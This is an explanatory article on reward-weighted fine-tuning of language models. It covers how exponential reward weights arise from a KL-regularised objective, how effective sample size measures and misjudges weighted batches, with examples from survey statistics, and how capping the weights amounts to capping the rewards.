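# Weight trimming and effective sample size in reward-weighted fine-tuning

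## What is reward-weighted fine-tuning, and why do its weights become extreme?

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a language model to imitate scored responses, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The model, or an earlier copy of it, writes several responses to each prompt, and a program, a person or another model scores them. The method is popular because anyone with working fine-tuning code can implement it by multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The weight is usually an exponential function of the score, so modest differences in score can become very large differences in weight, and a handful of responses can end up supplying nearly all of the training signal.

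A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt x, written π(y|x). So the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, which reinforcement learning, the field the method comes from, calls a policy. The policy that produced the training responses is called the sampler, written μ. It may be the current model, a frozen older copy or a mixture of several models.

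Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example responses and adjusts its parameters to make them more probable. The loss is the sum of −log π(y|x) over the examples, and minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the gradient of this loss with an explicit weight of 1 on every example. Replacing each 1 with a non-negative weight w changes the loss to the sum of −w · log π(y|x). The crudest choice is a weight of 1 for responses that pass a check and 0 for the rest, as in *WHALE* (2026), where a model trains only on its own attempts that a verifier accepts.

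The reward r(x, y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. Because prompts differ in difficulty, a reward of 0.6 may be high for one prompt and low for another. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt, and call the difference the advantage.

### From a goal to a weighted loss

The exponential form of the weight follows from a particular goal. Fix one prompt and look for the distribution q over responses that maximises

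E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ μ)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the sampler. KL(q ‖ μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q/μ); it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β, the temperature, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the scored responses provide information only about the kinds of response that the sampler produces, and because maximizing reward without restraint tends to bring out flaws in the scoring.

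The solution has a closed form:

p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the sampler, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result without calculus, by rearrangement. Taking logs of the formula for p gives r = β log(p/μ) + β log Z, and substituting this into the goal yields

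E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ μ) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The term β log Z does not depend on q. The remaining divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so p is the unique best distribution. This step is exact whenever Z is finite, which is guaranteed if the reward has an upper limit. According to Dymetman, control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers had the formula well before researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

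Suppose the sampler answers a prompt correctly one time in ten, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, correct answers are weighted e² times as heavily as wrong ones, and the target distribution p is correct about 45% of the time. At β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, and p is correct about 94% of the time. The target only shifts probability among answers the sampler can already produce.

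What remains is to get a neural network to behave like p. Nobody can write p directly into the parameters, so training minimises KL(p ‖ π), the divergence of the model from the target, averaged over prompts. Apart from a constant, that is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses drawn from p. The available responses come from μ instead, but multiplying each one by p/μ, which equals exp(r/β)/Z(x), makes up the difference. The loss is then

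average over x and over y from μ of: −[exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)] · log π(y|x)

which is supervised fine-tuning with a weight on every example.

Unlike the formula for p, this last step is a projection, which finds the nearest distribution that the network can represent. It also swaps the direction of the divergence. By the identity above, the model that best serves the original goal minimises KL(π ‖ p), whereas the weighted loss minimises KL(p ‖ π). If the network can represent p, both lead to p. Otherwise they can lead to different models, and can even move the model in opposite directions. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method for robot control, gives a small example with a one-dimensional action, two high-reward regions and a bell-shaped policy that can cover only one of them. (Its target also contains a bonus for randomness.) From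 a starting point near the worse region, minimising KL(π ‖ p) pulls the policy further into that region, while the weighted fit pulls it towards the better region on the far side.

In the same example, the weighted loss on a finite batch also often gives a different result from the average loss. With 1,024 sampled actions per batch, the weighted fit moved in the direction that is correct under the average loss in only 26.4% of batches. The sampler rarely reached the better region, so most batches lacked the few heavily weighted actions that determine this direction.

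### Three kinds of reward weight

The name "reward-weighted regression" comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands produce a desired hand movement. They built on an older framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton that treats rewards as if they were probabilities and so needs them to be positive. Because their rewards were unbounded, they used an exponential transformation, τ · exp(−τr), to make them positive, where r acts as a cost and τ corresponds to 1/β. They then divided the weights by their sum over the whole batch. The method is called "regression" because their policy was a bell curve around a linear function, which reduced the weighted fit to weighted least squares. The algorithm re-estimated τ at every round instead of keeping the temperature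 fixed, which made convergence four times faster in a toy problem.

Later writers use the name loosely. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) applies it to weighting by the return itself (the reward added up over time), with no exponential. The two weights behave quite differently, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

Advantage-weighted regression, or AWR, replaced the reward in the exponent by the advantage. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, tested it on simulated walking and running robots. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

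1. Run the current policy and add the results to a buffer that also holds data from earlier rounds.
2. Fit a second network that predicts the average return from each situation, for use as the baseline.
3. Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer, with weight exp(advantage/β) on each.

The sampler μ is thus a mixture of past policies. Peng and colleagues derived the weight from the KL-constrained objective above, but fixed β at 0.05 instead of adjusting it to meet a stated limit. They also found that some weights grew "excessively large" and made the gradients explode, so they capped the weights. *CAWR* (2025) groups AWR with the exponential form of reward-weighted regression and several later algorithms, and notes that this family reduces to plain imitation at infinite temperature.

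AWR's buffer holds situations that old policies met, which only approximate those the new policy will meet, because a robot's actions change what it encounters next. A language model that answers in a single turn doesn't need this approximation, since its prompts come from a dataset and don't depend on its responses. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies AWR to this setting. For each prompt, it samples several responses, uses their mean reward as the baseline instead of training a second network, and divides the advantages by their standard deviation so that the temperature no longer depends on the units of the reward.

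The weight can also be the raw reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) use this weight in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, where their ReFit algorithm trains a model to ask useful questions in a conversation. They aim to maximize expected reward with no KL penalty. They write expected reward as the average of r · (π/μ) over the sampler's responses, then replace the ratio u = π/μ with 1 + log u, which never exceeds u. Apart from a constant, this gives the average of r · log π, which is a fine-tuning objective weighted by reward. If rewards are non-negative, this average plus the constant is a lower bound on expected reward. The bound equals expected reward when the model equals the sampler, so a model with a higher bound than the sampler also has higher expected reward. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose when the model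 differs from the sampler.

Raw and exponential weights lead to different targets. The target distribution of any weighted loss is proportional to μ · w, so under ReFit it is proportional to μ · r. Adding a constant to every reward changes this target. For example, if the added constant puts all rewards between 9 and 10, the weights are nearly equal and training is close to plain imitation. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes only the step size. With exponential weights, dividing by Z(x) cancels an added constant, while multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature.

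Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a variant, SWiFt, that subtracts a mean from the rewards and divides by a standard deviation. Its weights can be negative, and training lowers the probability of responses with negative weights. With such weights, there is no target distribution in the above sense, and tools built for non-negative weights must be changed before they can be used.

### What the baseline changes

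If the loss includes the normaliser Z(x), subtracting a baseline from a prompt's rewards has no effect, because every weight for that prompt and Z(x) itself are multiplied by the same factor, exp(−baseline/β). In practice, AWR and similar methods leave out Z(x), so the baseline matters a great deal. Sanokowski and colleagues show that without the normaliser, each prompt's loss is multiplied by Z(x) in the total, so some prompts count for more than others, even with unlimited data.

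Suppose the sampler gets one pass/fail prompt right 10% of the time and another right 90% of the time, with β = 0.2. With raw rewards in the exponent and no normaliser, Z is about 15.7 for the hard prompt and 133.7 for the easy one, so the easy prompt counts 8.5 times as much, although the model has less left to learn from it. Subtracting each prompt's average reward as a baseline changes these values to about 9.5 and 1.5, so the hard prompt counts 6.4 times as much. The baseline changes how much each prompt counts in training but leaves the target for each prompt the same.

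*AWAC* (2020), a close relative of AWR, gives three arguments for dropping the normaliser. First, the normaliser affects only the relative weight of situations, not of actions within a situation. Second, the mix of situations in old data is wrong for the new policy anyway. Third, a sufficiently expressive network should cope with small to moderate variation. Sanokowski and colleagues agree that dropping the normaliser is harmless if every situation gets its own unrestricted fit. But they argue that with a shared network, it can change the overall direction of the gradient, and also the final compromise when the network cannot match every target. AWAC's second argument is weaker for language models than for robots, because somebody chose the mix of prompts, presumably for a reason.

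In AWR's own experiments, removing the baseline also noticeably hurt performance. The full algorithm far outscored reward-weighted regression on most tasks (a return of 9,136 against 1,400 on a simulated running robot), but the two methods differ in their reuse of old data as well as in the baseline. They tied on one task, a trotting dog.

### Why exponential weights spread

For two responses to the same prompt, the baseline cancels and the ratio of their weights is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). A response whose reward is higher by the temperature β therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. A gap of 2β gives it about 7.4 times the weight, and a gap of 5β about 148 times. The table shows how five responses to one prompt share the total weight.

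| Reward | Raw reward as weight | Exponential, β = 0.5 | Exponential, β = 0.1 | Exponential, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 10.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 15.1% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 18.5% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 22.6% | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 33.7% | 82.9% | 97.9% |

The exponential weights are hardly more unequal than the raw rewards at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.05 a single response has almost all the weight. The model then learns that response's peculiarities, such as its length, its phrasing or a lucky guess, along with whatever made it good.

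The weights remain unequal in larger batches because these also contain outliers with higher rewards. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 responses typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With the temperature set to half a standard deviation, that response gets about 650 times the weight of a response with an average reward.

A higher temperature β evens out the weights but reduces the improvement in reward. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reward under the target exceeds the sampler's by σ²/β. With a temperature of half a standard deviation, the target's average is therefore two standard deviations above the sampler's, and the sampler produces a response that good only about once in 44 attempts. The few such responses in a sample get large weights because they must represent the many that the target would produce.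 Extreme weights therefore appear whenever the target favors responses that the sampler rarely produces, and better code would not prevent them.

### The same problem in surveys

Survey statisticians have long worked with unequal weights. A survey weight is the number of people in the population whom one respondent represents, and it starts as one divided by the respondent's chance of selection. If a survey interviews one in 500 city dwellers and one in 5,000 villagers, each city respondent starts with a weight of 500 and each villager with 5,000. Statisticians then adjust the weights for people who did not answer, and again to make the weighted totals for age, sex or region agree with a census. Because these adjustments multiply, a young man from a remote district, in a group that seldom answers, may end up with dozens of times the average weight, and the national estimate then depends heavily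 on his answers. The statisticians' remedies (measuring how much information a weighted sample holds, trimming the largest weights, adjusting to known totals) apply to any list of non-negative weights, including those in a training batch.

### Defining a target and correcting for a sampler

The comparison with surveys fails in one respect. Survey weights correct for who got into the sample, in order to recover a fact about a population that existed before the survey. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is the likelihood ratio π/μ, the probability of a response under the model in training divided by its probability under the sampler. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this ratio as a correction for selection bias in logged data before they replace it with their bound. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses likelihood ratios similarly,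 to reweight the tokens of an existing dataset without changing the underlying training objective.

A reward weight divided by Z(x) is also a ratio of two distributions, p over μ. Here, though, the choice of reward and temperature defines p, so a different temperature gives a different p. Reward weights therefore define the distribution the model is trained to match, whereas likelihood ratios correct for data that came from a distribution other than a fixed target.

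He and colleagues penalise distance from both the sampler and a fixed reference model. Their single weight is the product of two factors. An exponential of the advantage favours better responses, and a power of the ratio of the reference model's probability to the sampler's moves the starting point part of the way from the sampler back to the reference model.

Trimming affects likelihood ratios and reward weights differently. A trainer who limits a likelihood ratio, as the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO do in their own way, is still estimating the same quantity but accepts some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate. Limiting a reward weight changes the target distribution p itself, so the model would learn a different distribution even with unlimited data.

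## How many examples is a weighted batch worth, and when is that number misleading?

When a few responses hold most of the weight in a batch, the batch contains less information than an equally weighted batch of the same size. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. Leslie Kish published the formula in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. It uses only the weights, so it is quick to compute but ignores everything else about the responses.

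### Kish's formula

Suppose a batch has n examples and each gives a measurement y. In a survey, y could be a household's income. In fine-tuning, it could be one component of the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters. The weighted mean of the measurements is

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To find its variance, treat the weights as fixed numbers and assume that the measurements are independent and all have the same variance σ². Multiplying a measurement by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. The weighted mean therefore has variance

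σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

A plain average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The design effect is the weighted variance divided by σ²/n, the variance that n equal weights would give. This comes to n · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², or the average of w² divided by the square of the average of w. Since the average of w² equals the squared average plus the variance of w,

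design effect = 1 + variance(w) / mean(w)² = 1 + CV²

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The ESS is n divided by the design effect. It equals n when all weights are the same and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS, so for a single prompt it doesn't depend on the baseline or on whether the loss includes the normaliser Z(x).

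The ESS can also be interpreted without variances. Suppose we draw pairs of examples at random, with replacement, choosing each example with probability proportional to its weight. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) shows that the ESS is the average number of pairs we have to draw to get one whose two members are the same example.

A formula almost the same as Kish's arose separately in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution (the target) from samples of another. Each sample's weight is its probability density under the target divided by its density under the distribution it was drawn from. In a 1992 technical report, Augustine Kong defined the ESS as n times the variance of a plain average of n draws from the target, divided by the variance of the weighted average. He approximated this by n / (1 + variance(w))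 for weights that average 1. Kish's derivation needed no approximations, but Kong's needed several because his weights, like reward weights, are random and depend on the samples they multiply.

### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt, with the advantages in the table below. With the temperature β set to 0.5, each response's weight is exp(advantage/0.5).

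| Advantage | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| −0.9 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.2% |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 4.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.23 | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.95 | 16.6% |
| 1.5 | 20.09 | 67.4% |

The weights add up to 29.8 and their squares to 435, so the ESS is 29.8² / 435, or 2.0. The top response accounts for 403 of the 435. The design effect is 3.9, so a weighted average over this batch has about twice the standard error of a plain average over eight responses. But weighting also raises the mean advantage from 0 to 1.16. Doubling the temperature to 1 would raise the ESS to 4.4 and lower the weighted mean advantage to 0.70.

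Other formulas give different counts for the same weights. Perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the weight shares, gives 2.9 here, and one divided by the largest share gives 1.5. Martino and Elvira show that these two formulas and Kish's belong to one family, whose members differ in how much they emphasize the largest weights. In two simulated scenarios, members that emphasize the largest weights more than Kish's formula does came closest to the true ratio of variances. All of these counts use only the weights, so they share the limitations described below.

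### The limit for large samples

The ESS of a small batch varies from batch to batch. As the number of responses to a prompt grows, the ESS fraction (ESS divided by n) settles down to a value that depends only on the sampler μ and the target distribution p. The average weight tends to Z(x), and dividing each weight by Z(x) gives the density ratio ρ = p/μ. The ESS fraction therefore tends to

1 / E_μ[ρ²]

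The average of ρ under the sampler is 1, because p is a probability distribution and its probabilities sum to 1. The variance of ρ is therefore E_μ[ρ²] − 1. By definition, this variance is the chi-squared divergence of p from μ, so

ESS fraction → 1 / (1 + χ²(p ‖ μ))

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, repeat this derivation for the likelihood ratio between a model in training and the older model that wrote its stored responses. They also derive an upper bound on the ESS fraction that also applies to reward weights. The average of ρ² under μ equals the average of ρ under p, and the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Since the average of log ρ under p is KL(p ‖ μ), the limiting ESS fraction is at most exp(−KL(p ‖ μ)). They use this bound to argue that stored responses should lose priority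 exponentially with age.

The quantity 1 + χ² is called the coverage coefficient in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on logged data without collecting more. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's coverage coefficient as the average, under that policy, of its density ratio to the policy that produced the data. For p and μ this is E_p[p/μ] = 1 + χ², and the limiting ESS fraction is its reciprocal. (The paper's chi-squared divergence includes a factor of one half, so its formula is one plus twice the divergence.) In the paper's main theorem, on learning from an imperfect reward estimate, the number of logged examples needed to do nearly as well as a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient. A target with an ESS fraction of 1% therefore needs on the order of a hundred times as much data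 as one that coincides with the sampler.

How fast the fraction falls depends on the distribution of rewards. If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the average of its square is exp(2m/β + 2s²/β²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

ESS fraction = exp(−(s/β)²)

The mean reward under the target is s/β standard deviations above the sampler's. The next table shows the cost of each step up.

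| s/β (also the rise in mean reward, in standard deviations) | ESS fraction | Upper limit exp(−KL) | Responses needed for an ESS of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 88% | 128 |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 272 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 14% | 5,460 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.1% | about 810,000 |

Raising the improvement from one standard deviation to two takes 20 times as much data for the same ESS, and going from two to three multiplies the data needed by another 148. At the bottom of the table, the KL limit is far above the true ESS fraction. For normal rewards, the limit is the square root of that fraction, so a trainer who monitors only the KL divergence can badly overestimate how much data supports the target.

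These figures depend on the upper tail of the normal distribution, where rarer responses have ever larger weights. Rewards with a limited range have no such tail. Take a pass/fail reward and a prompt that the sampler answers correctly one time in ten. The density ratio p/μ can't exceed 10, because the probability of a correct answer can rise at most from 0.1 to 1. The limiting ESS fraction therefore never falls below 10%, however low the temperature. At β = 0.1, s/β is 3 and the normal formula would give 0.012%, but the true value is about 10%. The formula is useful for continuous reward-model scores if their distribution is roughly bell-shaped, but it is misleading for a verifier's pass/fail rewards.

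### When the weights are related to what they multiply

Kish's derivation assumes that every measurement is equally variable, whatever its weight. He had in mind what survey statisticians call haphazard weights, which vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Reward weights depend on the reward, so the assumption fails for any outcome related to reward.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct Kong's derivation and show where it relies on something similar. It has four steps:

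1. Ignore the bias of the weighted average and work only with its variance.
2. Approximate the variance of the ratio Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ by a Taylor expansion.
3. Expand again to separate the weights from the measurements, and drop the remainder.
4. Replace the unknown averages of w and w² by the averages in the sample.

The remainder dropped in the third step is the covariance, under the target, between the weight and the measurement's squared distance from its mean. If responses with large weights tend to have measurements far from the mean, this covariance is positive and the true precision is lower than the ESS indicates; if the covariance is negative, the true precision is higher. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that the remainder was not guaranteed to be small. Elvira and colleagues searched for a published derivation of the fourth step and found none.

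When rewards are normally distributed, the remainder can be calculated exactly when the quantity being measured is the reward itself. For large n, the variance of the weighted mean reward is E_p[ρ · (r − r̄)²] / n, where r̄ is the target's mean reward. The ESS formula replaces the average of this product with the product of the averages. The correct variance is 1 + (s/β)² times as large, because the responses with the largest weights also have rewards furthest above the target's mean. For estimating mean reward, a batch is therefore worth only half its ESS at s/β = 1, a fifth at 2 and a tenth at 3.

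Elvira and colleagues simulated a sampler and a target that were bell curves of equal width with different means. The formula again overestimated the true ESS at every sample size they tried (4, 16 and 256), and the gap grew as the means moved apart. When the two curves had the same mean but different widths, the formula could instead underestimate the true ESS. With a sampler moderately wider than the target, and 16 or 256 samples, the true ESS exceeded n. The weighted sample was then better than an equally large sample from the target itself, because the wider sampler produced more of the extreme values that contribute most to the variance. Kish's formula can never give more than n, so its result fell below n even though the weighted sample was better. A low ESS therefore doesn't prove that a weighted estimate is poor.

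Survey statisticians know this second kind of error well. Henry and Valliant (2015), in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, simulated surveys of American tax returns filed by tax-exempt organisations. They built an artificial population of 50,000 returns from real ones and drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000) to estimate the population's total liabilities and expenses. An organisation's chance of selection was proportional to the square root of its assets, so large organisations were over-represented and had small weights.

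Kish's formula gave a design effect of about 1.3, which implies a moderate loss of precision. The true design effect was 0.50 to 0.51 for liabilities and 0.56 to 0.65 for expenses, a large gain. By Kish's formula, a sample of 1,000 returns was worth about 770, but for estimating liabilities it was worth about 2,000. The gain arose because big organisations had small weights, so multiplying each organisation's figures by its weight made the contributions to the total more even and the total more stable.

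Henry and Valliant also calibrated the weights, adjusting them to the known population totals for assets, revenue and the number of returns. Expenses are almost perfectly correlated with revenue (0.99), and after calibration the design effect for expenses fell to 0.02. Kish's formula can't register such a gain, since it makes no use of the outcome. The alternative that Henry and Valliant propose does. In an earlier conference paper, *A Design Effect Measure for Calibration Weights in Single-Stage Samples* (2013), they give a simple version of it:

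design effect ≈ (1 + CV²) · (σ_u² / σ_y²)

Here σ_y² is the variance of the outcome, and σ_u² is the variance of the residuals after regressing the outcome on the calibration variables. The full version adds terms for the correlation of the weights with these residuals and with their squares. For liabilities, the full version was within about 6% of the truth, whereas the simple version was 83% to 98% too high. For expenses, the full version was 8% to 25% too high, but the design effect was only 0.02, so the error was a few thousandths.

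Kish's formula did little harm in a second simulation, where the starting weights were all equal and the adjustments to them were small. Henry and Valliant drew simple random samples from a population of 21,588 people to estimate how many received Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and adjusted the weights for age and ethnicity. Kish's formula overstated the true value by 6% to 7% when that value was computed one way and by about 18% when it was computed another. Henry and Valliant advise caution when a survey deliberately links the weights to the outcome, and note that Kish warned in 1992 that his measure could mislead.

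Reward-weighted fine-tuning makes such a link deliberately, but the tax-return result doesn't apply directly. In that survey, large outcomes had small weights. In fine-tuning, the outcome that matters is the gradient, and a response with a higher reward can have a larger or smaller gradient. If the model already assigns a probability near 1 to every token of a response, the gradient is close to zero, however good the response is. A good response to which the model assigns low probability has a large gradient, and a long response sums contributions from more tokens.

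In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling ESS precedes collapse when a model trains on outdated responses. They state that the variance of a weighted gradient is about the variance of a single gradient divided by the ESS, provided that weights and gradients are only weakly correlated. They also derive the reward baseline that minimises the variance of their gradient estimate, which is an average of the rewards where each response counts in proportion to w² times the squared length of its gradient. A response with a large weight and a long gradient therefore contributes far more to the noise than its weight alone would suggest.

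One possible fix is to multiply each weight w by the length of its example's gradient before applying the formula. This adapts a proposal by Elvira and colleagues, who multiply each weight by the size of the quantity it weights. In the batch of eight, if seven gradients have the same length and the top response's gradient is twice as long, the adjusted ESS is 1.5 instead of 2.0. If the top response's gradient is half as long as the others, the adjusted ESS is 2.9. Standard training code doesn't report the length of each example's gradient, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues computed it exactly with little extra running time, so the adjustment is feasible.

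### A full score for useless responses

A batch can also have the highest possible ESS when it contains nothing worth imitating. The sampler answers the earlier pass/fail prompt correctly one time in ten, so all eight responses in a group are wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Their rewards and weights are then equal, and the ESS is 8. If one response is right and β = 0.2, its weight is 148 times that of each wrong one, and the ESS is only 1.1 even though this group contains a correct answer to imitate.

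Martino and Elvira note that equal weights, and hence the maximum ESS, can occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when all the samples lie in a flat region far from most of the target's probability, or when they lie very close together. For a language model, the second case would be eight nearly identical responses that all receive the same reward. The ESS is 8, although the model has effectively learned from one piece of text. Elvira and colleagues point out that resampling (drawing a new equally weighted set from the old one in proportion to the weights) returns the ESS to n even if the new set consists of n copies of one sample.

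A high ESS also doesn't guarantee precise estimates of rare events. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the sampler and the target are the same standard normal distribution, so every weight is 1 and the ESS is n. If the sample is used to estimate the probability of a value more than α from zero, the relative error grows without limit as α grows, but the ESS stays at n. With α = 4, the probability is about 1 in 16,000, and 1,000 samples give an estimate whose standard error is about four times that probability. Similarly, if a model produces a harmful kind of response once in 16,000 attempts, a batch with an ESS of 1,000 will usually contain no instance of it, so training on that batch provides almost no direct evidence about it.

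The ESS formula can't give a value below 1, so it can't show how bad the worst cases are. At s/β = 3 with normal rewards, the limiting ESS fraction is 0.012%, so 1,000 responses are worth about 0.12 of a response. The formula still gives at least 1 for such a batch, overstating the limit by a factor of eight or more. The batch of eight above shows a milder version of this problem. If its advantages, which have a standard deviation of 0.84, came from a normal distribution with that spread, s/β would be 1.67 and the limiting ESS fraction about 6%. That is about half a response out of eight, compared with the 2.0 that the formula gives. Small samples usually miss the rare responses that would have had the largest weights, so the remaining weights look more even than they should.

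Two other numbers help catch these failures. The average reward in the group shows whether it contains any good responses, and the number of distinct responses shows whether any are duplicates.

### Pooled, per-prompt and per-token counts

A training batch usually contains many prompts, with several responses to each, so there is more than one way to apply the formula. Pooled ESS uses all the weights in the batch together. Per-prompt ESS uses only the weights of one prompt's responses. If W_j is the total weight of prompt j, and ESS_j its own effective sample size, the two are related by

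pooled ESS = (Σ W_j)² / Σ (W_j² / ESS_j)

When every prompt has the same total weight, the pooled ESS is the number of prompts times the harmonic mean of the per-prompt values. A batch of 100 prompts, each with an ESS of 2, has a pooled ESS of 200. That may be enough for a stable gradient step, but the model effectively has only about two responses to learn from for each prompt. Pooled ESS is more relevant to the noise in a single update, while per-prompt ESS shows how well the sample represents each prompt's target.

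When total weights differ between prompts, the pooled ESS also reflects that imbalance. In the earlier pass/fail example with β = 0.2 and many responses per prompt, the ESS fraction is 11% for the hard prompt (10% success rate) and 90% for the easy one (90% success rate). If the loss includes the normaliser, both prompts have the same total weight and the pooled fraction is 20%. If it omits the normaliser and subtracts each prompt's average reward, the hard prompt has 6.4 times the total weight of the easy one, and the pooled fraction is 7.5%, lower than either prompt's own. A drop in pooled ESS can therefore come from a few dominant responses or a few dominant prompts, which call for different remedies.

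Pooling also treats responses to the same prompt as independent evidence. They usually resemble one another more than responses to different prompts do, because they share a subject. Survey statisticians face the same issue when they interview several people from one household or village. For equal weights and m responses per group, Kish's formula for the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) · ICC, where the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two members of the same group. With eight responses per prompt and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, so a batch of 512 responses would be worth about 213 responses to separate prompts, before any loss from unequal weights.

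Counting tokens instead of responses gives a much larger ESS. If each response in the batch of eight has 200 tokens, and every token takes the weight of its response, the token-level ESS is about 408, though the ESS fraction is still 25%. All but a few of those 408 tokens come from the same handful of responses, so the token-level ESS is a poor measure of the variety in what the model is learning. If the responses differ in length, the token-level fraction changes too, because a longer response repeats its weight more often.

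With likelihood ratios, every token has its own weight, and both the ESS count and the ESS fraction depend on the level at which one computes them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the per-token ESS fraction as one divided by the average squared ratio. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, this equals exp(2a), where a is the average log-ratio under the sampler and is negative. As with normal rewards, the ESS fraction is then the exponential of minus the variance of the log-weights.

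The same paper's experiments show how far off the normal formula can be. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the measured per-token fraction matched the formula at training step 10 but fell below one half at step 11. The average log-ratio was then −0.15, for which the formula gives 74%. The formula's estimate didn't fall below one half until step 14. A few very large ratios are enough to cause such a gap because the measured fraction depends on the squares of the ratios.

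The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the token ratios were independent, the response-level ESS fraction would be the per-token fraction raised to the power of the number of tokens. A per-token fraction of 99% over 500 tokens would then give 0.7% for whole responses. Because the same data can give such different values, ESS is comparable between two training runs only if it is computed at the same level in both. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compute it over whole responses.

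### Bias in small groups

The ESS measures random error, which shrinks as a trainer adds data. Small groups also produce a systematic error. The weighted loss divides each weight by Z(x), which a trainer doesn't know exactly but can estimate by the average weight in the prompt's group. This amounts to dividing each weight by the group's total, which gives every prompt the same total weight. The resulting weights are called self-normalised. An average that uses them is a ratio of two random quantities, and its expected value generally differs from the ratio of their expected values.

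With reward weights, the estimated mean reward is too low, because a weighted average of the rewards in a group can't exceed the group's best reward. With normal rewards and s/β = 2, the target's mean reward is two standard deviations above the sampler's, but the best of eight responses is on average only 1.42 standard deviations above it. The weighted average in groups of eight therefore falls short of the target's mean by more than half a standard deviation on average, and adding more prompts with eight responses each doesn't close the gap.

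The pass/fail prompt with a 10% success rate and β = 0.2 gives a similar result. The target is correct 94% of the time, but with self-normalised weights in groups of eight, correct answers receive only 55% of the weight on average. This is mainly because 43% of the groups contain no correct answer, and the weights of the wrong answers in those groups still sum to one. In groups of 64, correct answers receive about 93% of the weight. Group size therefore changes what the model learns to imitate, even at the same temperature.

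The squared bias generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the variance in proportion to 1/n, so Kong's derivation could ignore bias for large samples. Elvira and colleagues warn that for small n the formula can indicate good performance when the bias is large. In fine-tuning, the relevant n is the number of responses per prompt, often eight or sixteen, rather than the thousands in the whole batch.

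Dividing by the total weight of the whole batch, as Peters and Schaal did, makes this bias small when the batch is large, but prompts with a large Z(x) then count for more than others. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the bias without this side effect, but for a fixed budget it means training on fewer prompts.

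## What does a cap on the weights do to the training objective?

A cap replaces every weight w with min(w, c), where the trainer picks the constant c. For exponential reward weights, capping the weights at c gives exactly the same training run as capping the rewards at β log c, so all responses that score above that level get the same weight.

### Capped weights and capped rewards

The exponential function is increasing, so the smaller of two exponentials is the exponential of the smaller exponent. Since c equals exp((β log c)/β),

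min(exp(r/β), c) = exp(min(r, β log c)/β)

If a response with reward r has weight exp(r/β), capping the weight at c is equivalent to replacing the reward with min(r, β log c). Two otherwise identical training runs, one with capped weights and one with capped rewards, therefore have the same losses, gradients and final model, whatever the network and batch size.

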